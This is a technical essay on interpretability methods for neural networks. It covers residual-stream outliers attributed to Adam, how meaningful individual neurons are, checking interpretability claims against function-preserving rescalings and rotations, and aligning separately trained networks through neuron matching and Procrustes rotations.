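Most large language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, and Adam distinguishes between axes. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the result is approximately the sign of each gradient.

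For two weights with gradient (3, 4), gradient descent moves in the direction (−3, −4), while Adam's first step is in the direction (−1, −1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only along the new first axis, which is the direction (−0.6, −0.8) in the old coordinates. Gradient descent moves in that direction in either coordinate system because, unlike Adam, it is rotation-equivariant.

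In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) use this dependence to build an optimizer that rotates each gradient into other coordinates, applies an axis-dependent update there, and rotates the result back. It trained language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, on models with up to 8 billion active parameters. The choice of axes therefore affects learning, and the stored axes are not the best choice.

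An analyst should also check which optimizer trained each part of a model. In its idealized form, the newer optimizer Muon replaces all the singular values of a gradient matrix with a single value. This update rotates with the gradient, so it favours no stored axis. But as Gong and colleagues note, developers often keep Adam-style updates for the embedding and unembedding, which both connect to the residual stream.

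### Outliers in the residual stream

The coordinates of the residual stream differ in size, even though one can rotate the whole stream without changing the network's function. Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

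They also used kurtosis, because they wanted a measure without a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is 20 and the others are normal draws with variance 1, the kurtosis is about 74. The model's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, and rotating them at random brought it almost exactly to 3. A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of special axes, but there may be special axes even when it is 3.

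Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes:

- **Normalization.** LayerNorm's gains and its subtraction of the mean depend on the axes. A model with one shared gain and no subtraction performed equally well, and its outliers were at least as pronounced.
- **Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make some axes better than others. But rotating the weights of the trained model changed its loss much less than a new random seed did.
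- **Shared axes during training.** The researchers placed fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, then trained from scratch. With one shared rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. With a different rotation at every connection, only small traces of the effect remained there.

The rotated models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need the outliers to work well. The outliers seem to arise when many layers store their weights in the same axes. After ruling out other causes, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer produces them, but they did not test another optimizer.

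That test has since given the result they expected in a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on children's stories. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which is rotation-equivariant. Adam reached the same loss in about one-sixteenth as many steps, so developers of large models would be unlikely to switch optimizers just to remove the outliers.

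Kurtosis measures how unevenly values are spread over the coordinates. It does not show what an outlier coordinate represents, or whether the many ordinary coordinates represent anything individually.

### Choosing the stream's axes in advance

If a transformer doesn't need particular axes in its residual stream, an experimenter should be able to choose them. Oskin (2026) did so in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, using 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 small. One experiment inserted a fixed rotation into the stream partway through the network. Twenty-five runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. Another experiment drew a set of axes at random and added a training penalty for activations that were correlated across them. The models adopted the prescribed axes in their earlier layers and did as well on later tests as before.

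Training was unstable, and only five of nine ordinary runs produced a usable model. Oskin averages only over runs that converged, so the results show that good models can use many different axes, but they don't show that every run will produce a good model.

Even within one model, the meaning of the axes changes between layers. Oskin found that the directions representing concepts turned together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. An analyst who identifies a direction at layer 4 may therefore need to adjust it before looking for the same concept at layer 8.

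Other directions in the stream matter because they affect the network's output. The unembedding has one direction for each token, and the stream's component along it helps set that token's score. Oskin found that turning attention's value vectors 10 degrees towards the directions relevant to the prediction raised the loss 64 times as much as turning them 10 degrees at random. When each position kept its own value instead of averaging over positions, the ratio fell to 1.05. This suggests that attention's mixing in the ordinary model avoids the directions that determine the prediction. Rotating the whole network rotates those directions and the unembedding together, so claims about them still hold afterwards, unlike claims about a particular coordinate, such as coordinate 7.

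### Neurons have axes of their own

Neurons differ from stream coordinates because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The architecture therefore distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, whichever optimizer trains the network.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much those axes matter in an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained the later ones, and then repeated the process on the next layer. This raised the error about as much as replacing the frozen layers with random, untrained ones. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, and more so for deeper layers.

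Networks that perform well can still differ in which features their neurons represent. Brown and colleagues reordered the neurons of separately trained networks to match them as closely as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. Trained networks usually matched less closely than networks with random weights. The nonlinearity requires some features to lie on the neuron axes but does not determine which ones.

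It also doesn't guarantee that one neuron has one meaning. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to apparently unrelated things. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. This idea led many researchers to replace neurons with directions found by sparse autoencoders. Several studies from 2026 challenge that choice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

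### How much one neuron means

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, makes the strongest claim that individual neurons are meaningful. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to the gradual extension of what a neuron detects. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

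Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. The retrained version had an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The essay concludes that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first training another model to untangle them.

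The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what qualifies as a single job, and Cammarata acknowledges this by calling the argument a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's estimate concerns a different quantity, since someone could know the main job of most neurons and still not know how they work together.

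*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

The sparsity result depends partly on the trained coordinates. In a SwiGLU layer, multiplying a neuron's up weights by 100 and dividing its down weights by 100 makes its activation 100 times larger but leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling can change which neurons rank as weakest by activation size alone, and therefore how much damage deleting them does. Ranking neurons by activation size times the length of their down-weight vector would avoid the problem, because rescaling leaves that product unchanged.

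The result also varies across models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Individual neurons in a large model may be readable, but a full account of one prediction would still involve hundreds of thousands of them.

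Anthropic's contribution asks about a neuron's output. A neuron always adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted these vectors and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They report three findings:

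- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.
- Its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks polysemantic when described by these unrelated inputs, but its output has one clear meaning. The 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, whereas Cammarata asked how many roles a pole has over many texts, so the figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. Both studies still conclude that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

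The finding about layers and Oskin's turning axes can both be true. A direction that turns 29 degrees still has a cosine of 0.87 with the original, so a concept can stay recognizable from one layer to the next. The studies also used models of very different sizes and measured different things.

The "John" neuron has its effect through negative activations, which add the opposite of its output vector to the residual stream. That sign is a convention, because flipping the signs of a channel's up and down weights in a SwiGLU layer reverses both the activation's sign and the output vector, leaving the layer's output unchanged. An analyst should therefore identify a pole by what it adds to the stream, not by its sign.

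These results do not extend to the axes of the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition probably occurs in the stream but not in the neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and using it everywhere would create too much interference. If so, single neurons can be meaningful even if single stream coordinates are mixtures of features.

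### A rule for judging an axis

To judge an axis, an analyst should ask what fixes it and use the first of the four answers below that applies.

| What fixes the axis | Test | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function | One can define the axis from invariants or from named inputs and outputs | The direction the unembedding uses for "cat" | A fact about the computation |
| The architecture | A fixed operation acts on that coordinate separately | A ReLU neuron or SwiGLU channel | What the neuron detects and writes, without its number or arbitrary scale |
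| The optimizer | The axis stands out after training, but moves if one rotates the training coordinates or changes the optimizer | An outlier coordinate of the stream | A fact about this trained model, with the optimizer named |
| Nothing | Other axes would do equally well, and no test separates this one from them | A direction chosen from a plane of tied singular values | The subspace, not the axis |

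A neuron can meet the first test as well as the second, because the function computed by an identifiable network determines its neurons up to the known symmetries. Architecture can also single out a subspace without singling out the axes within it. Rotary position embeddings, for example, single out pairs of query and key coordinates but not the two axes within each pair.

The last two answers are the hardest to tell apart because analysts can rarely retrain a large model, but they can still compare its coordinates with random directions. Suppose an analyst searches all 768 coordinates of a stream and reports that coordinate 300 tracks sentence length. Because coordinate 300 was chosen as the best of 768, the analyst should compare it with the best of 768 random perpendicular directions, using new text for the test. If coordinate 300 does no better, there is no evidence that training tied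 sentence length to that coordinate in particular. If it does much better over many random draws, the analyst has found a meaningful direction and should store it as a vector, which must be rotated whenever the weights are.

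## Testing an explanation by rewriting the network

An analyst can sometimes prove that a claim is invariant, as with the singular values of a head's weight-matrix product. But many conclusions come from programs that compute scores, rank components and apply thresholds, which makes an algebraic proof impractical. The analyst can instead run the whole analysis on two sets of weights that compute the same function.

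### The procedure

1. **Draw a random symmetry.** This could be a scale factor for each attention head or a rotation of the residual stream. It must be exact, or later differences could come from a change in the function.
2. **Apply it to a copy of the weights.**
3. **Compare the outputs on the same data.** If they differ by more than rounding error, the rewriting contains a mistake and the test is invalid.
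4. **Repeat the analysis** on the copy with the same data, settings and random seed.
5. **Compare the conclusions.** Any change beyond numerical error shows that the conclusion depended on the coordinates.

The last step has to allow for changes that the rewrite should cause. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls a quantity equivariant if it changes by a known rule under each symmetry. For example, if the test reorders heads, the analyst must match the old head numbers to the new ones before comparing. If it rotates the residual stream, a direction in the stream should rotate too.

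The analyst also has to decide which output the rewritten network must preserve. Centring the unembedding, as TransformerLens does, changes the logits (the raw scores for each token) but not the predicted probabilities, so it can test a claim about the probabilities but not one about the logits.

Scaling by powers of two avoids most rounding problems, because computers can store the scaled weights exactly unless a number becomes too large or small. For other symmetries, the analyst can repeat the test in higher precision, which reduces rounding errors but not a real dependence on coordinates. If the analysis uses random numbers, a second run on the original weights with a new seed shows how much the result varies even when the weights stay the same.

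### What rescaling does to gradients

Bum Jun Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* applies this test to rankings of a model's components by the size of their weights' gradients. Engineers use these rankings to decide which attention heads to prune (remove).

Take a head with one query weight, 2, and one key weight, 3, and let the input be 1 at both positions. The attention score is 2 × 3 = 6. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of score. The query weight's gradient is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the key weight's is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Now multiply the query weight by c = 4 and divide the key weight by 4:

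| | Query weight | Key weight | Score | Query gradient | Key gradient | Combined gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.80 |
| After | 8 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.375 | 4 | 4.02 |

The rescaling divides the query gradient by 4 because a change in the query weight is now multiplied by a smaller key weight. It multiplies the key gradient by 4 for the opposite reason. A second head with query and key gradients of 2 each has a combined gradient norm of 2.83, so it ranks above the first head before the rescaling and below it afterwards.

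### Why any ranking is possible

Kim proves that rescaling can put components in any order of raw gradient norm. Let g_Q and g_K be the norms of a head's query and key gradients. After rescaling by c, the combined norm S satisfies

S² = g_Q²/c² + c²g_K².

The product of the two terms is always g_Q²g_K², so their sum, S², is smallest when they are equal, where S² = 2g_Q g_K. S² changes continuously with c and grows without limit as c approaches zero or infinity, so S can take every value from √(2g_Q g_K) upwards.

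We can put the heads in any order by assigning them increasing target norms, all above the largest of their minimums. Each head can reach its target through its own scale factor. Rescaling one head doesn't change the other heads' gradients, because their weights and the network's function stay the same. In the example, the minimums are 1.73 and 2.83, so the two heads can have norms of 3 and 4 in either order.

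The proof requires both gradients of every head to be nonzero and every head to have its own scale factor. In grouped-query attention, it therefore applies to whole groups.

Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small text model, and exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads. The scale factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. No logit moved by more than 0.00001, and no prediction changed.

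### Audits of trained models

Kim measures the output difference as the largest absolute change in any logit on any test example. The top-k overlap is the number of components that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. If the top three heads are 2, 5 and 9 before rewriting and 5, 7 and 11 afterwards, the overlap is 1/3.

The main study consists of 66 audits of DistilBERT, BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa models trained on four language-understanding tasks. Each audit rescaled either the query-key or the value-output pairs in one layer, with factors from 0.125 to 10. The largest output difference was 0.000015, and no prediction changed. The median top-3 overlap was 1/3, so in a typical audit, two of the three heads ranked most important were replaced.

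Two random sets of three heads out of 12 also have a median overlap of 1/3. However, in 324 further audits of DistilBERT, the mean overlap was 0.51 with the widest range of factors, compared with 0.25 expected by chance, so the rankings were not entirely random. The mean overlap was 0.79 with factors between 0.5 and 2.

The problem also appeared in other kinds of model:

- The median top-3 overlap was 1/3 in an image classifier, GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, and 1/2 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The only changed prediction was at one token position in GPT-2-large, because of rounding.
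- In three of TinyLlama's SwiGLU layers, the median overlap between lists of the top 128 channels was 0.35.
- In six low-rank adapters, which are small trained additions to a model, the median top-12 overlap was 0.42 for one group of three and 0.33 for the other.

In eight ordinary public models, Kim found that the norms of paired matrices differed by a factor of at most 1.43. A scale factor of 2 changes that ratio by a factor of 4, so even scale factors from 0.5 to 2 can create much larger imbalances than training did. But some compression programs deliberately rescale or rotate weights, and engineers may then rank components by gradient.

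### One model, two pruned versions

In the most striking case, Kim tested an ELECTRA model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. Kim rescaled the query-key pairs in every layer and ranked all 144 heads by raw gradient norm, once with the original weights and once with the rewritten ones. The 22 lowest heads in each ranking were selected for removal, and 18 heads were in both sets. Pruning by the original ranking gave 50.92% accuracy, close to guessing, while pruning by the ranking from the rewritten weights gave 94.84%. The unpruned model scored 95.18%.

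Following the list from the trained weights removed all 12 heads in the last layer, while following the list from the rewritten weights kept two of them. The list from the trained weights was worse, so it is not safe to use a model's original coordinates by default.

This was the largest gap in 14 such audits, and it came from the widest range of scale factors. With value-output factors between 0.5 and 2, the gap was still 17.9 percentage points for a RoBERTa model that detects paraphrases. For another RoBERTa model, trained on film reviews, the lists differed but the accuracies stayed within one percentage point, so similar accuracy after pruning does not show that two rankings identify the same heads as important.

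### Testing with rotations

The test also works for measurements of activations. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested parallel analysis by rotating the residual streams of five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Parallel analysis counts the directions along which token vectors vary more than chance would predict. It estimates chance by shuffling each coordinate's values among the tokens.

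The effect of that shuffling depends on the axes. Suppose all the token vectors vary along a single line. If the line is a coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the total variation along it unchanged, so the method finds no direction that stands out. If the line is diagonal, shuffling breaks the correlation between coordinates, and with enough tokens the method finds one such direction. A rotation can therefore change the number of directions the method finds from zero to one.

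Karasan used the count in a score to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Karasan first checked that the rotations preserved the outputs. In the median comparison, the rotations changed the count for 79% of passages and the decision for 26%. In a control on four of the models, a new random seed without rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores based on inner products changed by less than 0.0000001 under rotation and distinguished the passages about as well as the count-based score.

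An analyst can find some failures using algebra alone. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) discusses published comparisons of attention heads that use cosines between singular vectors in the heads' own coordinates. Stretching those coordinates unequally changes the cosines but not the subspaces that the heads read from the residual stream, so an analyst can compare the subspaces instead.

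### Four remedies

Kim ablates a head and measures the root-mean-square change in the logits. This method gave the same top three heads in all 66 audits, but it requires a separate run of the model for every head.

The analyst must remove the same thing from both versions of the network. A change of basis inside a head leaves the head as a whole unchanged but changes what its individual coordinates represent. In the earlier 2×2 example, value coordinate 1 contributes [[2, 0], [0, 0]] to the product W_O W_V. After a change of basis with G = [[1, t], [0, 1]], it contributes [[2, t], [0, 0]]. Increasing t can make the effect of deleting value coordinate 1 arbitrarily large while the complete head stays the same.

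The effect of setting a head's output to zero also depends on where the model stores its biases. Suppose a head writes a constant 5, which comes from its value bias, plus a part that varies with the input. Zeroing the head removes both. If TransformerLens first moves the 5 into the layer's output bias, zeroing the head removes only the varying part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model. Replacing a head's output with its average, called mean ablation, removes only the variation, so it has the same effect whether or not the bias has been moved. But mean ablation may be less informative. In pilot tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), it often barely distinguished between groups of heads.

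**Multiplying a weight by its gradient** cancels the scale factor, because rescaling multiplies the weight by that factor and divides the gradient by it. When the query weight above is rescaled from 2 to 8, its gradient falls from 1.5 to 0.375, so the product stays at 3. For a matrix, Kim multiplies the norm of the weights by the norm of their gradient. This adds almost no computation, but it fails if coordinates inside a head have different scale factors. For example, with weights (1, 1) and gradients (1, 1), the product of the norms is 2. Doubling the first weight and halving its gradient changes the product to √5 × √1.25 = 2.5.

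Before computing the gradients, Kim balances each pair of matrices by rescaling them to have equal norms, which is a canonical form for scale. In the ELECTRA case, both versions then selected the same heads. Because balancing uses a single factor, it cannot undo a rewrite that stretches different directions by different amounts. In a head without rotary positions, this can be fixed by splitting the singular values evenly between the two matrices, which leaves only rotations free, and rotations don't change gradient norms.

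**A score defined on the product.** In the one-weight example, the loss changes by 0.5 per unit of the product of the two weights, whatever c is. For matrices, let M = BA, and let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. Kim's score is the norm of

Π_B Z + ZΠ_A − Π_B ZΠ_A,

where Π_B projects onto the directions that B can write and Π_A onto the directions that A reads. This removes the part of Z that no small change to B or A could follow. What remains depends only on M, so the score withstands every invertible change of basis if B and A have full rank. It scores a whole head, not the separate coordinates inside it. It also requires the loss to depend on the two matrices only through their product, which rules out query-key pairs with rotary positions.

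The table compares the scores for a head's value-output pair. Kim's attention audits tested only the first kind of change, and the other entries follow from algebra.

| Score | One scale factor per head | Rotation inside the head | Any invertible change of basis | Moving the value bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient norm | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zeroing the head | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacing the head's output with its average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
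| Weight norm times gradient norm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient norm after balancing by one factor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Product score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The gradient-based scores fail in the last column because the output matrix's gradient depends on the value bias. Moving all value biases into the output bias before the analysis fixes this for every score in the table.

### What a pass leaves open

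An explanation can stay the same when the network is rewritten and still be false. Suppose a head's value-output product is [[0, 2], [1, 0]], so it doubles input 2 and writes the result to output 1. An analyst who mistakenly swaps rows and columns will report that it doubles input 1 and writes the result to output 2. The analyst will get the same wrong answer after any change of basis inside the head, because the product doesn't change.

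Invariance does not necessarily make a score useful. Kim pruned 28 attention heads from a RoBERTa model in four rounds, each time removing those with the lowest gradient scores. With raw gradients, two equivalent versions of the model lost different heads and had accuracies of 89.22% and 89.95%. With balancing, both versions lost the same heads, but their accuracy was lower, at 88.24%.

A passing result also applies only to the symmetries tested. Weight times gradient chose the same top three heads in all 66 audits, but its value changes under an unequal stretch. A test that only reorders and rescales ReLU neurons would miss the hidden symmetry that moves the point where a neuron switches on.

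The number of random draws of scale factors needed depends on the conclusion being tested. If a score uses only ordinary arithmetic and is not invariant under positive rescaling, nearly every draw will change it, so one is usually enough. A ranking or a yes-or-no decision can stay the same for many draws and change on the next, so analysts should test these with several draws and a wide range of scales.

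*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two objections to defining interpretability by symmetry. The first is that it is unclear how violating a symmetry makes an interpretability method fail in practice. The ELECTRA case is a concrete example of such a failure. The second is that favouring symmetries people find easy to interpret could hide structure that affects the model's behaviour. This objection is weaker for exact symmetries, which come from the architecture and leave every output unchanged. It does apply to claims about training, since a raw gradient correctly describes the next step of gradient descent in the current coordinates. A claim about that step should fail the rewriting test, and the analyst should report it as a fact about those weights.

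## Comparing separately trained networks

In the rewriting test, the analyst chooses the symmetry that relates the two networks. When two networks are trained separately from different random starting weights, or seeds, nobody knows in advance which symmetry relates them, if any does. The analyst has to search for a symmetry, apply it to one network's weights, and see what difference remains.

### Matching neurons

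With one hidden layer, finding the best order means pairing each neuron in network A with a different neuron in network B so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly without trying every pairing.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) used two measures of similarity between neurons. Activation matching takes the inner product of two neurons' activations over a dataset. Weight matching uses no data and adds the inner product of the neurons' input weights to that of their output weights. Reordering neurons to maximize this total also minimizes the squared distance between the two networks' weights, because reordering does not change the norm of either network's weights.

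These two networks both compute ReLU(x₁) + 3ReLU(x₂):

| Neuron | Input weights | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A2 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| B1 | (0, 4) | 0.75 |
| B2 | (0.25, 0) | 4 |

B1 is a rescaled copy of A2, and B2 is a rescaled copy of A1. The weight-matching scores are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| A2 | 6.25 | 12 |

The correct pairing scores 4.25 + 6.25 = 10.5, but the wrong one scores 0.75 + 12 = 12.75. The algorithm picks the wrong pairing because A2 and B2 both have large output weights. Balancing each neuron's input and output norms before matching fixes this. The correct pairing then scores 8 and the wrong one 3.46, and the matched weights agree exactly.

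Deeper networks are harder to align because reordering one layer also reorders the columns of the next weight matrix. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best joint order is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, so no efficient exact method is known. Their algorithm reorders one layer at a time by solving an assignment problem with the other layers held fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It usually takes seconds to a few minutes, but it can miss the best order.

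### Matching a whole transformer

A transformer's residual stream can also differ by a rotation. Suppose the rows of X_A are model A's stream vectors for a set of tokens, and the rows of X_B are model B's vectors for the same tokens. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the rotation or reflection R that brings X_B R closest to X_A. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

X_BᵀX_A = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

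This amounts to replacing every singular value with 1. For example, if A's vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and B's are the same vectors after a quarter turn, (0, 2) and (−1, 0), then X_BᵀX_A = [[0, −1], [4, 0]], with singular values 4 and 1, and R = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. Multiplying B's vectors by R gives A's vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 1).

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* combines this with the matching of heads and neurons:

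1. **Prepare the weights.** Fold the normalization into the neighbouring matrices. ReLU neurons and SwiGLU channels, which the paper's GPT-2 models do not have, also need their scales balanced.
2. **Find one rotation for the whole stream** by solving the Procrustes problem on the weights that read from it and write to it.
3. **Match the heads in each layer.** The cost of pairing two heads is the squared distance between their query-key products plus the squared distance between their value-output products. Using the products avoids a search for the basis inside each head. With rotary positions, the cost must also include the part of the scores that depends on distance.
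4. **Match the neurons in each layer** by their weights after the rotation.

The rotation affects which heads and neurons look similar, so these steps may need to be repeated. The paper also describes learned matching, which starts from this solution and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks whose weights are about halfway between those of the two models.

### The line between two networks

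Researchers often judge a match by averaging the two networks' weights and testing the result. Averaging the balanced versions of A and B above, with B's neurons in their original order, gives a network with two identical neurons that computes ReLU(1.37x₁ + 2.37x₂). At (1, −1), A and B both output 1, but their average outputs 0. After matching, the average is the same as A.

The loss barrier measures this effect as the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two networks exceeds a weighted average of the two networks' losses. Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected. In 2021, Entezari and others conjectured that most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are linearly mode connected once their neurons are in the right order.

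Ainsworth and colleagues then found the first zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier. They also constructed a counterexample with good solutions that no reordering connects. Ordinary training did not produce these solutions, so the counterexample does not refute the conjecture. But it shows that if the conjecture holds, it depends on training as well as architecture.

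According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), earlier results on pairs of networks did not show that one reordering of a network connects it to all the others at once. The paper found that a single reordering can keep barriers low between two runs throughout training. In *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023), Chijiwa tested whether a reordering also maps one run's weight updates onto the other's. The match improved with width in two-layer networks, but in modern architectures it was weak or broke down after hundreds of steps. Two runs can therefore stay linearly connected even when their weight updates do not match.

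In transformers, reordering alone left large barriers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* reports these for small models:

| Matching method | Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | GPT-2-style model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, with the stream only reordered | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with the stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 |

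Learned matching paired almost the same heads and neurons as weight matching and mainly refined the rotation. Weight matching had therefore found good pairs, and much of its remaining barrier came from an imprecise rotation. Someone who used only weight matching might have attributed that barrier to a difference between the models.

Two networks can work differently even if the barrier between them is zero. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂) and is trained on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Its output depends only on x₁ when a = 1, and only on x₂ when a = 0. Every value of a from 0 to 1 gives the same outputs on the data, so the barrier between these two networks is zero. But at (1, −1), the network with a = 1 outputs 1 and the network with a = 0 outputs 0. A zero barrier needs particular caution after learned matching, because that method searches for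 a low loss near the midpoint, and the barrier measures the same loss.

### Networks without interchangeable neurons

If symmetry causes the barriers, networks built without it should need no matching. Lim and colleagues tested this by fixing some of each neuron's weights at random constants, in a different pattern for each neuron. All the networks in a comparison shared these constants. A second design kept all the weights trainable but used an activation function that mixes neurons. The table gives the barrier at the midpoint:

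| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, after Git Re-Basin | Mixed activations | Some weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |

With fixed weights, the wide networks were almost linearly connected without any matching, even though their trained weights were often about as far apart as those of ordinary networks. A large weight distance after matching therefore does not imply a high loss barrier.

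The fixed weights had to be much larger than typical starting weights for the method to work well. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Fixing weights at zero in a different pattern for each neuron is enough to remove the reordering symmetry in theory. But networks with such zeros still had high barriers, and matching lowered them about as much as in ordinary networks, because their neurons could still perform one another's functions on the data. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel may be able to infer its value from neighbouring pixels.

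Bürgin and colleagues measure how interchangeable two neurons are by how much larger the trained weights must be if the neurons swap roles. Large fixed weights give each neuron a different starting point, so taking on another neuron's role requires large trained weights. This makes neurons less interchangeable, especially when the data vary in many directions, because the starting points are then further apart. Averaging two 64-neuron networks produced a network whose training accuracy was 46.4 percentage points lower than the originals' on two-dimensional data, but only 6.1 points lower on 32-dimensional data.

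Training can therefore give each neuron the same role in every run, but the large fixed weights also restrict which features the network's neurons can easily learn.

### A different rotation for every seed

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studied whether separately trained transformers differ mainly by a rotation of the residual stream. One set of models had 104,448 parameters and processed sequences of brackets. The other consisted of nine versions of Pythia-70m, a public language model with 71 million parameters, each trained from a different seed.

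McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. It was below zero when the autoencoder came from another seed, both in the bracket models and in the later layers of Pythia. McCann then used Procrustes to fit a rotation from a single batch of activations. Explained variance rose to at least 0.97 in the bracket models with shared embeddings and to between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

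These scores overstate how well the individual features match. In the bracket models, the autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, reaching an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that aligned only the mean and covariance could therefore score well. A stricter test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations in two models rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so the rotation recovers a substantial part of the features' behaviour, but far from all of it.

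The fitted rotations looked completely random. For an orthogonal matrix R of width d, the squared distance from the identity matrix I is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R,

where tr R, the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation. With d = 512, the expected distance is √1024 = 32, and McCann measured 31.99 on average. R was also no closer to a reordering of coordinates than a random rotation would be. Coordinate 7 in one model therefore says nothing in general about coordinate 7 in another, even if training makes a few coordinates stand out within each model. Part of the randomness could come from the fitting, since Procrustes barely constrains R in directions along which the activations hardly vary.

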